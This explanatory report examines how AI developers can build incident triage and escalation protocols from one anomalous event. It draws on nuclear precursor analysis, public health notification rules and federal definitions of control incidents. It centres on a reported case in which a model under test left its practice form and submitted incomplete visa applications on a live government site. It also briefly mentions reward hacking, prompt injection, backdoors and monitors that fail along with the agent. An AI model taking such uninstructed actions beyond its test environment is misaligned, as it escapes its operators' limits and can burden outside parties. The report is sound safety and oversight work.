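# Building AI incident response protocols from single anomalous events

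## What are anomalies, near misses and incidents, and what does a response protocol do?

An AI incident response protocol is a written procedure for when an AI system does something its operator did not expect. It sets out who does what, in what order and by when. Computer security teams have long used such documents, usually called playbooks or runbooks, and public health agencies have their own. AI developers adopted the practice later. Raunak and Cihon (2026) recount in *AI Incident Management* that the US government's AI Action Plan gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the job of bringing AI into the standards and practices that incident response teams already use.

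*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted an incomplete visa application there. A response protocol would have to start with what the first person to notice this should do next.

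The episode looks minor in hindsight. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had stayed secure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which does not name the organisations involved, ranks cases of this sort well below the company's earlier cybersecurity incidents. But the person reading the log does not know any of this yet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one filing to May 2026 and nineteen more to August, and reviewers found the pattern only later, while reading transcripts, the stored records of what a model wrote and did during a run.

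### The basic terms

When someone first discovers the filing, it is an anomaly, which is an observed action or output that departs from what the operator expected, before anyone knows whether it matters. Many anomalies turn out not to matter. For example, a test script pointed at the wrong web address could leave much the same trace as a model that searched for the live form.

After investigation, an anomaly can be classified as an incident or a near miss. An incident is an event that caused harm or broke a control. A near miss caused no incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. The visa filing did no reported harm, but it was an incident because the model broke a control by leaving the practice environment in which it was supposed to work. If a network filter had stopped the submission at the last step, the same behaviour would have been a near miss. Because the model would have behaved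 identically in both cases, anyone trying to understand it should want to hear about near misses as well as incidents.

Triage is the first sorting of a report by urgency and type, and whoever does it has incomplete information. For the visa filing, it would help to find out in the first half hour whether the run is still going, whether anything reached a system outside the company, and whether other copies of the model are working on the same task.

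Escalation means passing the event to people with more authority or wider expertise, who might be the head of security inside a developer or the State Department outside it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes what it calls incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated authority, from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

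A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to escalate or act. An example is "If a model under test submits anything to a live government website, call the head of security." With a trigger in place, a junior engineer doesn't have to decide alone whether a half-filled visa form is serious enough to interrupt a senior colleague's evening. A severity level is a grade that sets how quickly and on what scale the team must respond to an event. At a low grade, the team might log the visa filing and repair the test by the end of the week. At a higher grade, it would halt every evaluation with internet access the same day.

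### When the AI system is the source

The fullest official definitions are in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices published in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the document as the most detailed federal guidance on securing sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which developers test models. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where NIST's slides from May still used "AI". The change reflects the current administration's terminology and does not limit the definitions to machines more intelligent than people.

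The agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which "one or more SI agents takes significant uninstructed actions" and so compromises policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to limit the task or maintain human oversight. These limits may be explicit or implicit. The event may occur in development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects no one outside. A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

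Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident, and most of the definition fits easily. Nobody told the model to use the live site, and assigning it a practice form set at least an implicit limit. The doubtful word is "significant", because the definition gives no threshold and one could argue that an incomplete form nobody processed falls short. But submitting an application to a government is a significant act even when nothing comes of it, and the definition uses "significant" to describe the action. The agencies list the degree of impact separately, among the factors that make an incident more or less severe.

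The agencies compare this definition with NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident, which roughly covers events that jeopardise information or information systems without lawful authority, and violations of law or security policy. An AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or the information on it is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being directed to. The visa model used a public form and didn't break into anything, so its case was only a control incident. Some of the agencies' other examples are even less like conventional hacking, such as an agent that moves physical machinery, contacts outsiders or carries out financial transactions without authorisation. A security team watching for damage to its own network would have no particular reason to notice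 any of these.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides commands in a web page that an agent reads (prompt injection) or plants a backdoor in the model, the agencies treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. They give little argument for this rule, but the case for it is fairly clear. An injected agent has an attacker behind it, and security teams already know how to look for attackers and close off their routes. When an agent oversteps on its own, there is no attacker to shut out, so the fix has to be in the model, its instructions or its environment. Investigators could also learn little from a combined count about how often agents overstep on their own.

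The exclusion depends on what caused the event, which responders often don't know during triage. A log entry that shows only a submission to the State Department looks the same whether the model acted on its own or followed text that someone had planted on a page it read earlier. It makes sense to record the event as a suspected control incident, respond to it as one, and reclassify it if responders later find that an attacker was involved.

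### Other ways of drawing the line

Five months earlier, at a workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon of NIST had divided the field differently, into two working categories. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", the AI system is the target, as when somebody steals the model, poisons its training data or attacks the servers it runs on. In an "AI-induced incident", the system's development, use or malfunction causes harm without any such compromise. This includes deliberate misuse, such as a criminal getting help with a biological weapon, and malfunctions such as reward hacking, in which a model games the measure used to score it. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, also described AI as a deceiver, which can write more convincing fraudulent messages for an attacker or serve as a decoy for a defender.

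The visa filing fits neither category well, because nobody attacked the model and an AI-induced incident requires harm. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on the workshop's findings, now refers to harms from misuse, malfunction "or unintended actions". This wording covers the behaviour but still requires harm. The October test is better for early warning, because a broken limit can show up well before anybody gets hurt.

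The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also uses harm as the dividing line. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. They define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, is an AI hazard. Both terms have a "serious" form, which covers deaths and irreversible disruption, among other things. An AI disaster is a serious incident that may exceed a society's capacity to cope. The visa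 filing is a hazard at most, and only if stray applications could plausibly lead to harm, for example if thousands of them swamped a consular office. Perset and Aranda allow for this kind of escalation, noting that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) goes further than the OECD by counting near misses as incidents outright. It also records that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

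| Definition | What decides | Where a near miss goes | The visa filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA | An uninstructed action compromises the operator's limits | Its own category, control near-miss | Control incident, if "significant" |
| Raunak and Cihon | An attack on the AI system, or harm from its use or failure | Covered only where an attack imminently threatens a system | Neither category |
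| Perset and Aranda | Actual harm | AI hazard | Hazard at most |
| *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* | Harm, or an event that could have led to it | Incident | Incident, if harm could have followed |

One organisation would therefore respond to an instruction to "escalate all incidents" by reporting the visa filing to senior staff, while another would only log it. Statutes that require companies to report events add their own definitions.

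### What a protocol settles in advance

Anomalies, near misses and incidents all go through the same response cycle, which NIST, NSA and CISA divide into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. To prepare, a developer limits what its agents can reach, agrees on severity grades and rehearses. Detection means monitoring for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work. Staff respond by collecting evidence and shutting the activity down. To recover, they verify that containment holds before any agent resumes. They also report to affected parties, the government and the public. For the visa filing, this would mean stopping the run, keeping the transcript, cutting the test off from the live site, telling the State Department, and rerunning the test only after somebody has checked the new barrier. The scheme builds on older ones. A workshop abstract from NIST (2026)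 describes the traditional four phases (preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; post-incident activity) and warns that each needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent. Revised guidance from NIST (2025) ties incident response to how an organisation manages cybersecurity risk more widely, and the October practices draw on it directly.

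A protocol turns the preparation into decisions made in advance. It names who decides and who takes over when that person is unavailable. It also sets how quickly they must act and when that time limit starts. Hoefer, discussing another of Anthropic's disclosures, points out that event, detection and notification can be far apart. The May visa filing reached US officials in early October, about five months after the event but much sooner after the review that found it. A protocol also specifies whether a single log entry is enough to act on, or whether people should wait for a second occurrence or an explanation, which can take a very long time to find.

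A response protocol also has to address the power to stop a run. Stopping costs money and annoys colleagues, and the person who sees the anomaly first may have no authority to do it. The agencies want developers to build the means to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly, and to write an automatically enforced control policy that matches intended responses to defined scenarios. Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers through security incidents, recommends drawing up a containment decision tree beforehand. It should cover what a team can isolate without breaking production, and the consequences of doing nothing. He says the teams that respond well "did the governance work when it was boring". The consequences of doing nothing are the easier item to forget. After May, doing nothing led to nineteen more visa applications, though no protocol could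 have prevented them until somebody noticed the first.

Severity scoring is the least settled part. The agencies tell developers to establish it for control incidents and near-misses, but they also list incident severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now each developer has to write its own scale.

Much of this carries over from computer security, but three properties of AI systems make it harder to apply. The first is that an agent given the same task twice may do different things. An engineer who repeats the visa test and sees nothing odd therefore has weaker evidence than it seems. If the model goes to the live site in one run out of fifty, twenty repeat runs will all come out clean about two times in three. Replay, which means running the system again in the situation where the anomaly arose, gives an estimate of how often the behaviour recurs, and a protocol has to specify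 how many runs are enough.

Copies of one model also share its faults. A developer may have thousands of copies at work, and whatever led one of them to the live form is present in all of them, whereas one human clerk's misfiled form is little evidence about the clerk at the next desk. An anomaly in one copy is therefore a reason to run a look-back search, which checks old records for earlier events of the same kind. These searches can miss events. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts for its cybersecurity incidents but overlooked a set that later turned out to contain one more.

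The cause may also be unknown when the decision is due. Anthropic disclosed the first three of those incidents on 30 July 2026 and published its assessment of the models' behaviour on 9 September, about six weeks later. Staff cannot wait that long to decide whether to halt the runs and whom to tell. They can still act if they have a case definition, which is a written test for whether a new event belongs to a known kind. Cases are often graded as suspected, probable or confirmed. Staff could grade the visa filing without knowing why the model did it. "Suspected" might require only a log entry showing a model under test on a live site outside its assignment, and "confirmed" might require a matching submission in the site owner's records.

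Such a definition would at first rest on one event, which may be a poor guide to the next. The question is whether an AI developer or deployer can use a single anomalous event to develop a standard way of triaging and escalating the next one before serious harm occurs.

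## How much can be learned from a single event?

The first visa filing alone proved that a model under test could leave its practice copy and submit a form on a live government website, and that the safeguards in place that day did not stop it. It did not show how often the behaviour occurs, why it occurs or what it would lead to next time. An engineer who dismisses one event as an anecdote is usually thinking about how often it happens, while a colleague who wants to act at once is usually thinking about the safeguard that failed.

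### Estimating a rate from one event

Suppose a developer ran 10,000 similar tests and found one such filing. The true rate could be very different from the obvious estimate of one in 10,000. At that estimated rate, a model that later does a million similar runs a day would make 100 filings daily.

Statisticians usually handle counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If a process produces λ events on average, the chance of seeing none is e^−λ and the chance of seeing exactly one is λe^−λ. The exact 95% interval for a count of one runs between two values of λ:

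- At the lower limit, one or more events would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Solving 1 − e^−λ = 0.025 gives λ = 0.025.
- At the upper limit, one event or none would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Solving e^−λ(1 + λ) = 0.025 gives λ = 5.57.

On average, 10,000 runs might produce between 0.025 and 5.57 filings, and a million might produce between about 2.5 and 557, so the top of each range is about 220 times the bottom.

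Ten thousand clean runs before the filing would not have shown the developer that the rate was zero. With no events in n runs, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, because e^−3 is about 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For ten thousand clean runs, the limit is equivalent to 300 filings a day at a million runs a day. A single event raises that limit only to 474, calculated in the same one-sided way. The bigger change is at the bottom of the range, because the event rules out a rate of zero.

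| Filings found in 10,000 runs | 95% range for the average | Range for a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (rule of three) | 0 to 3.0 | 0 to 300 |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.57 | 3 to 557 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 480 to 1,839 |

These figures hold only if the runs are independent and alike and the reviewers find every event. Both conditions are doubtful in the real case. Nineteen of the twenty known visa filings date from August, as one would expect if something about a particular test or model temporarily raised the rate. Reviewers also miss some events, so any count is a minimum.

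A harder problem is deciding, after seeing the event, which runs were "similar". The developer might count the event as one filing in 10,000 tests with practice forms, or as one departure onto the live web in a million test runs of every kind. The two estimates differ by a factor of 100, and the interval doesn't account for the choice between them or the reasons for it.

### When the harm settles the decision

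A developer can often decide whether to pause a system without knowing the rate. In an invented example, pausing the million daily runs costs $100,000 a day. If each stray filing causes $50 of clean-up work, even 557 of them cost less than $28,000, so the runs can continue while somebody repairs the test. If each one does $1 million of damage, pausing is cheaper even at the lowest plausible rate. The rate affects the decision only when each event does between roughly $180 and $40,000 of harm, and then it is worth narrowing the range of plausible rates, for instance by replay.

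Triage can therefore start with the possible harm and leave the rate until later. An incomplete visa form would rank low on possible harm, but the same behaviour in a test on a practice copy of a payment system would rank higher. If the harm would be irreversible, the average harm per event is a poor guide, and a developer might reasonably stop after one event even if another were unlikely for years.

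The chance of harm is also uncertain, and a single event that ended well is weak evidence of safety. If one filing did no damage, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a filing does damage is 95%. After twenty harmless filings, the limit falls to about 14%, again assuming the filings were independent.

### Studying one event from several sides

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, describe two ways organisations learn from events they seldom experience. One is to experience the event more richly, by collecting more of its details and having people with different jobs and aims interpret it. For the visa filing, the engineer who built the practice form would notice that it failed to load, someone who trains models would look at how the model then reasoned about its task, and a consular officer could explain how a stray application affects a queue. This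 produces more candidate causes and more ideas about what to look for in old records, but it doesn't add a second event, so the interval above stays as wide as it was.

The other way is to simulate experience. People can study near misses, and they can also construct variants that never came close to happening. For example, they can ask what would have happened if the form had been complete, if the site had taken payments, or if a thousand copies of the model had met the same broken page. March and colleagues recognize that this material is ambiguous. A near collision shows both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them, and an airline can draw either lesson.

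Nuclear safety has the most developed version of this exercise. In 1978 a review committee recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse precursors, meaning events that could have been the first part of an accident. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which a reactor core was damaged, the agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives the procedure:

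1. Plant operators report events to the NRC, as regulations require.
2. A contractor screens the reports against set criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system, and drops about 85% of them.
3. An analyst takes a computer model of the plant concerned. It holds a normal failure probability for each important component and operator action, and maps the combinations that end in core damage.
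4. The analyst sets the failures that really happened to certain, leaves the rest at their normal odds, and computes the chance that core damage would have followed.
5. Other analysts and the plant's operator review the result, and the NRC publishes it.

An event normally counts as a precursor if the probability of core damage given that event is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. If equipment was out of order but nothing set off an accident sequence, the analyst calculates how much the fault increased the probability of core damage while it lasted.

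For example, a windstorm on 10 August 2020 damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, both emergency diesel generators supplied power, and operators restored outside power about 25 hours later. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water, and operators bypassed the strainer.

NRC's *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds* (2021) treated the power loss, the clogged strainer and the failure to restore outside power within 12 hours as certain. The generators had worked, but it still gave them their usual probability of failing. The average core damage probability was 8 in 10,000, with a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. About 35% of that average came from one sequence of failures, in which both generators and both high-pressure cooling systems fail and power does not return within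 30 minutes.

The method measures how close an event came to disaster, separately from how it ended or whether anyone was at fault. NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* rates the storm as high in risk compared with other events, although the emergency systems stayed functional and there were no violations. The calculation also showed which protection had mattered most. Without credit for the portable backup equipment that US plants keep for such emergencies, NRC put the probability almost ten times higher. The agency then held a webinar for the industry and issued an information notice, so that plants that had never had such a storm could learn from this one.

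The full analysis took nearly seven months. To decide how closely to inspect a plant after an event, the NRC makes a rougher assessment within several days. The record of the storm includes a formal staff disagreement with that rougher assessment, so early assessments can be contentious even at an agency with decades of practice and a model of the plant.

Analysts also check other reports, going back as far as a year, for faults that overlapped with the event. In an example from the NRC, a reactor shuts down with every system working as designed. Twenty days later, a cooling system that was not needed during the shutdown fails a test. It would also have failed on the day of the shutdown, so the earlier event was more dangerous than it looked. An AI developer could similarly find that a monitor had been switched off during a run that ended harmlessly.

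A developer could not compute such a probability for the visa filing with much confidence. The nuclear figure draws on long records of how often pumps and generators fail, and even then some of the human-error figures for the portable equipment were placeholders. Making them five times larger raised the Duane Arnold result by 135%. Comparable rates for a network filter or a tired reviewer seem hard to obtain, and a monitor built on the same model as the agent may fail when the agent does. But the procedure is useful without the numbers. A team can write down what happened, list the safeguards that still stood between the event and serious harm, and ask whether each held by design or by luck. After the model pressed "submit", the main remaining safeguard was the State Department's own handling of the form, which the developer did not control.

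### Why counting near misses is not enough

An easier approach is to count small events and infer how many large ones will follow. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. In a 1969 study, Frank Bird put the last figure at 600 near misses. Later critics, including the safety engineer Fred Manuele, objected that nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because his records are lost. They also argued that rare fatal accidents often have different causes from frequent small ones. Defenders answer that Heinrich meant accidents of the same kind, and that minor events outnumber major ones almost everywhere. They are right on the second point, but it doesn't give planners a ratio they can use.

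The nuclear data support the critics. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors at US plants from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, the Duane Arnold storm and another loss of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. A manager could have halved the number of precursors by preventing 37 of the others, and most of the risk would have remained. Likewise, one stray visa application doesn't indicate that a developer will see 299 more harmless events before a serious one.

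### How a single event misleads

Hindsight makes some early events look like plain warnings, and the accidents that followed can seem more predictable than they may have been. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. A relief valve with the same function stuck open at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant.

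However, the NRC later gave the Davis-Besse event a score of one in a thousand, the lowest that qualifies for its list of significant precursors. An instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in March 1978 scored three in ten. If an analyst had had that list in early 1979 and worked down from the highest score, they would have reached Davis-Besse near the end. The score measures how close one plant came to core damage, but not how many other plants had a similar valve and operators with similar training. For an AI model with thousands of copies at work, how many copies could fail in the same way may matter more than how close one copy came to causing serious harm.

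Investigators also tend to settle on causes that suit them. The visa filing had several true explanations: a practice form failed to load, the test allowed internet access, and the model treated the live site as an acceptable substitute. A network team could close the case by adding a filter, and a training team by adjusting the model. An executive might prefer to call it a one-off. March and colleagues describe a tension between agreeing on an interpretation of history and getting it right, and people working to a deadline are more likely to settle for agreement. One remedy is to derive a testable prediction from each explanation. If the broken form was the cause, similar behaviour should appear in other tests with broken forms but not in tests with working ones.

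A rule can also fit the last event too closely. Blocking the visa site would have prevented all twenty filings, but it wouldn't stop a model from submitting a tax form or a job application. "Never let a model under test reach any website" would cover those cases, but it would make some useful tests impossible, and broad rules bring false alarms. A team can check a draft rule against the imagined variants by changing one feature of the event at a time, such as the website, the model or the reason the practice copy failed, and seeing whether the rule still catches it. This check can't cover variants that nobody thought of.

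These errors all come from reading too much into an event, but there is better evidence that organisations also read too little into events. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager whose mission failed.

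In further experiments, participants chose between safer and riskier courses of action. According to the study's supplement, both groups in one experiment received the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

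Some of this could be sensible updating, since a run of harmless events is evidence that such events tend to be harmless. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this did not explain the whole effect. The last part of their result suggests that better statistics may not keep a team alert. A manager could accept the range of 3 to 557 filings a day and still feel, after a quiet week, that the problem was under control. This is a good reason to set triggers before anyone has had time to get used to the behaviour.

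Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from complacency after a near miss. Newswise reported on a 2011 study in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after near misses. The wording of a report makes some difference. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, seen as disasters avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, seen as disasters that almost happened. People are more likely to take precautions after hearing the vulnerable version. But according to an article from AIHA, an association of occupational health specialists, people who hear that version take only about as many precautions as people who have heard of no near miss at all. So an incident report that stresses how close the event came to disaster may prevent complacency without producing any extra caution.

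The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced a similar drift through a whole organisation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals called O-rings, which the designers did not expect hot gas to damage. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the seal could withstand more, and accepted the risk. Gas eroded seals on later flights too, and each time the joint held and the engineers accepted a wider range of damage. On a cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed and Challenger's seven crew members died.

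Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it. The day before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer argued against flying in the cold, but years of signed judgements that erosion was acceptable weakened their case.

An AI developer could gradually come to accept anomalies in the same way if reviewers logged the first visa filing as known and harmless, since the next nineteen would match it. To prevent this, reviewers can compare every new event with what the test's designers originally expected, which here was presumably no submissions to live websites.

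## How does public health act on a single case of disease?

Public health agencies guard against this kind of drift by deciding in advance that, for some diseases, one case is enough to act on. A doctor who saw a patient with smallpox would not compare the case with last month's or wait for a second one. Once a laboratory confirmed it, the government would have to alert the World Health Organization (WHO) within a day.

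You can't estimate how common a disease is from one patient, just as you can't estimate how common stray submissions are from one visa filing. A doctor can still act on one case because other people collected most of the evidence long ago. Doctors already know that smallpox killed about three in ten people it infected, that it spreads mainly through close contact, and that vaccinating a contact within a few days of exposure can prevent the illness. WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, so the expected number of cases is zero, and even one means that something has gone badly wrong.

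Waiting also creates more work. If each patient infects two others, six rounds of infection produce 64 new patients and 127 in all. Health workers who could have phoned the first patient's contacts in an afternoon now have hundreds of people to find. The early measures take less effort, and officials can drop them if the contacts stay well.

On 13 July 2026, German authorities reported one confirmed Ebola case, an American humanitarian worker evacuated from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). The DRC had already confirmed about 2,000 cases, so this one barely changed the total, but the patient was in a German hospital and had a new set of contacts to monitor. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records praise for Uganda's rapid control of the same virus and grave concern about its growth in the DRC, where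 WHO (2026) reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by 17 November. The two countries differ in too many ways for this contrast to show how much speed mattered, but it does show how much can depend on the first few cases in a new place.

### The rules for notifying WHO

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country. Older versions covered only three diseases. Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues (2007), in *Global Public Health Security*, explain that the 2005 revision extended the duty to report to any "public health emergency of international concern", and that governments then needed a procedure for recognising one. That procedure is Annex 2. National officials apply it as follows:

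1. They check a list of four diseases: smallpox, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), any influenza subtype that is new in people, and wild-type polio, which comes from the naturally occurring virus and not from a vaccine strain. A single case that meets WHO's case definition obliges them to notify.
2. They check a second list, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola and Lassa. An event involving one of these obliges them to work through four questions.
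3. They put any other event of potential international concern through the same questions, even if nobody knows its cause.
4. If the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes, they must notify WHO.

Each question has several sub-questions, and a yes to any of them makes the answer to that question yes. The table summarises the sub-questions from the amended text published by WHO and applies them to a case of Lassa fever that reached Germany from Togo in 2016.

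| Question | What counts towards a yes | Lassa fever in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Many cases or deaths for the place and time, potential for high impact, or a need for outside help | Yes, since the disease can kill and can infect health staff |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | An unknown cause, an odd route or season, or a disease new to the country | Yes, since Lassa does not circulate in Germany |
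| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Links to similar events abroad, or a patient who recently travelled | Yes, since the patient came from Togo |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Restrictions after similar events, suspect exports, or enquiries from foreign officials or media | Arguable |

*Control measures following a case of imported Lassa fever from Togo* describes what the notification led to. On the night of 9 March, the laboratory told Germany's public health institute, WHO, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Togolese hospital where the patient had worked. Germany officially reported the case the next day. On 12 March, a feverish surgeon who had treated the patient in Togo was on his way to a specialised unit in the United States, where he tested positive a day later. Germany reported a second case of its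 own on 16 March.

Under the regulations, a country must be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, and it must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. For the four always-notify diseases, the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* starts a 24-hour limit when a case is confirmed, but lets officials talk to WHO earlier if they strongly suspect one. Local reporting requires even less proof. *Capacity of Public Health Surveillance to Comply with Revised International Health Regulations* found that more than 90% of the US jurisdictions surveyed wanted to be told of suspected and probable cases within 24 hours. A doctor can therefore report a suspected case, but more proof is required as the report moves up toward WHO.

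Amendments that took effect on 19 September 2025 did not change the four questions, the two-yes rule or the 24-hour limit. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows the changes. Step 3 now mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease "of unknown or novel cause", which would have described the first COVID-19 patients. Officials who have too little information to answer the questions "should" now keep WHO informed; the previous wording was "may". The amendments also add a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency. They do not bind the United States, which rejected them in July 2025, according to HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025).

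### Do officials apply the rules consistently?

For *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent ten fictitious events to the offices that handle notifications in 193 countries, and 142 replied. Seven outside experts judged the same events, and the researchers treated a verdict as correct if at least five of the experts shared it.

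The experts considered five of the ten events notifiable, and a median of 82% of the national offices agreed with them. For the four events the experts considered not notifiable, median agreement was 51%, about what chance would produce. The experts could not agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. The typical office correctly identified four of the five notifiable events and two of the four non-notifiable ones.

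The vaguer terms caused much of the disagreement. Officials agreed that arsenic in drinking water was serious, but split over whether a moderate rise in dengue was. On ten occasions, fewer than 60% of the offices chose the most common answer to one of the four questions, and five of those were on the question about a "significant risk" of international spread.

The two-yes rule leaves no room for discretion, yet the offices broke it in 15% of all assessments, and 64% of the offices did so at least once. This may have done more good than harm, because the officials seem to have been correcting a rule that was too broad. If every office had strictly followed its own answers, the typical office would have dismissed only one of the four harmless events and would not have caught significantly more of the real ones.

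Results from real events are similar. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, 124 of 175 events met at least two criteria, but an expert panel judged only 46 to be of international concern. Even if all 46 were among the 124, at least 63% of the notifications would have been false alarms.

Haustein and colleagues were not much worried about false alarms as long as notifications stayed few. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* counts only 24 American events posted on WHO's secure site by December 2011, including an oil spill and contaminated heparin, a blood thinner. At that rate, a false alarm takes up a few hours of some officials' time. An AI developer could tolerate a similar share of false alarms if each one only required a colleague to read a transcript, but probably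 not if each one stopped every run.

The test measured judgement on paper, but notification can fail before anyone applies Annex 2. A WHO audit from the same period found that the national offices were not yet a major source of early information. Haustein and colleagues attributed this to weak surveillance and poor communication within countries. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, only 5% of respondents said they had ever decided against notifying a potential emergency. One explained that officials had applied the instrument late, and another cited "maybe fear of its impact".

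### Defining a disease that has no name

The always-notify list depends on existing case definitions. When a new disease appears, investigators have to write a definition before they know the cause, usually based on symptoms, a place and a period of time.

WHO published a case definition for SARS on 15 March 2003. A suspected case was someone who had fallen ill since 1 February with a high fever and a cough or breathing difficulty, and had either been close to a patient or travelled to an affected area. A probable case also had a chest X-ray showing pneumonia or respiratory distress. Laboratories identified a new coronavirus within weeks. By 1 May, WHO had added test results to the definition and moved the starting date back to 1 November 2002 so that investigators could count earlier patients in southern China.

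A loose definition includes people with ordinary pneumonia, while a strict one misses patients. The first SARS definition was too strict for some purposes. When Rainer and colleagues (2003) tried WHO's criteria at a hospital screening clinic in Hong Kong, the criteria correctly excluded 96% of the people without SARS but identified only 26% of those who had it. The criteria described patients ill enough to be in hospital, and many people at the clinic were at an earlier stage and had not yet developed a cough.

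A developer that bases its definition on the visa filing could make the same mistake. If "suspected" requires a submitted form, reviewers will pass over a run in which the model opened the live site, filled in half the fields and ran out of time. It seems better to keep a broad definition for triage and a narrower one for counting cases and studying causes, and to tighten only the narrower one as evidence comes in.

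### One paralysed patient in New York

In June 2022 a young adult in Rockland County, north of New York City, went to an emergency department with fever, a stiff neck and two days of weakness in both legs. The patient had never had a polio vaccine. In the CDC's weekly bulletin, Link-Gelles and colleagues (2022) describe what happened next.

The doctors reported the case without needing to suspect polio, because sudden limb weakness of this kind is itself reportable under a surveillance scheme for acute flaccid myelitis. Throat swabs and spinal fluid tested negative for the usual viruses. The state laboratory found poliovirus type 2 in stool samples from the eleventh and twelfth days of illness, and the state told the CDC on 18 July. Genetic sequencing showed that the virus descended from the weakened strain in the oral vaccine, which the United States had stopped using in 2000, and that it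 had been changing for up to a year as it passed between people. Officials told the public on 21 July, and vaccination clinics opened the next day.

Scientists also tested wastewater samples for polio that local treatment plants had been saving to monitor COVID-19. They found related virus in samples from as early as 25 days before the patient's first symptoms, and later samples showed that it was still circulating.

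One patient justifies all this effort because the ratio of infections to paralysis is known. Type 2 poliovirus paralyses roughly one in 1,900 of the unvaccinated people it infects, so one paralysed patient suggests something like 1,900 infections, with a Poisson interval of about 50 to 10,600. Even 50 infections would be an outbreak, and only about 60% of two-year-olds in the county had had their polio vaccinations. AI developers have no such ratio for estimating how many unseen events lie behind a visible one.

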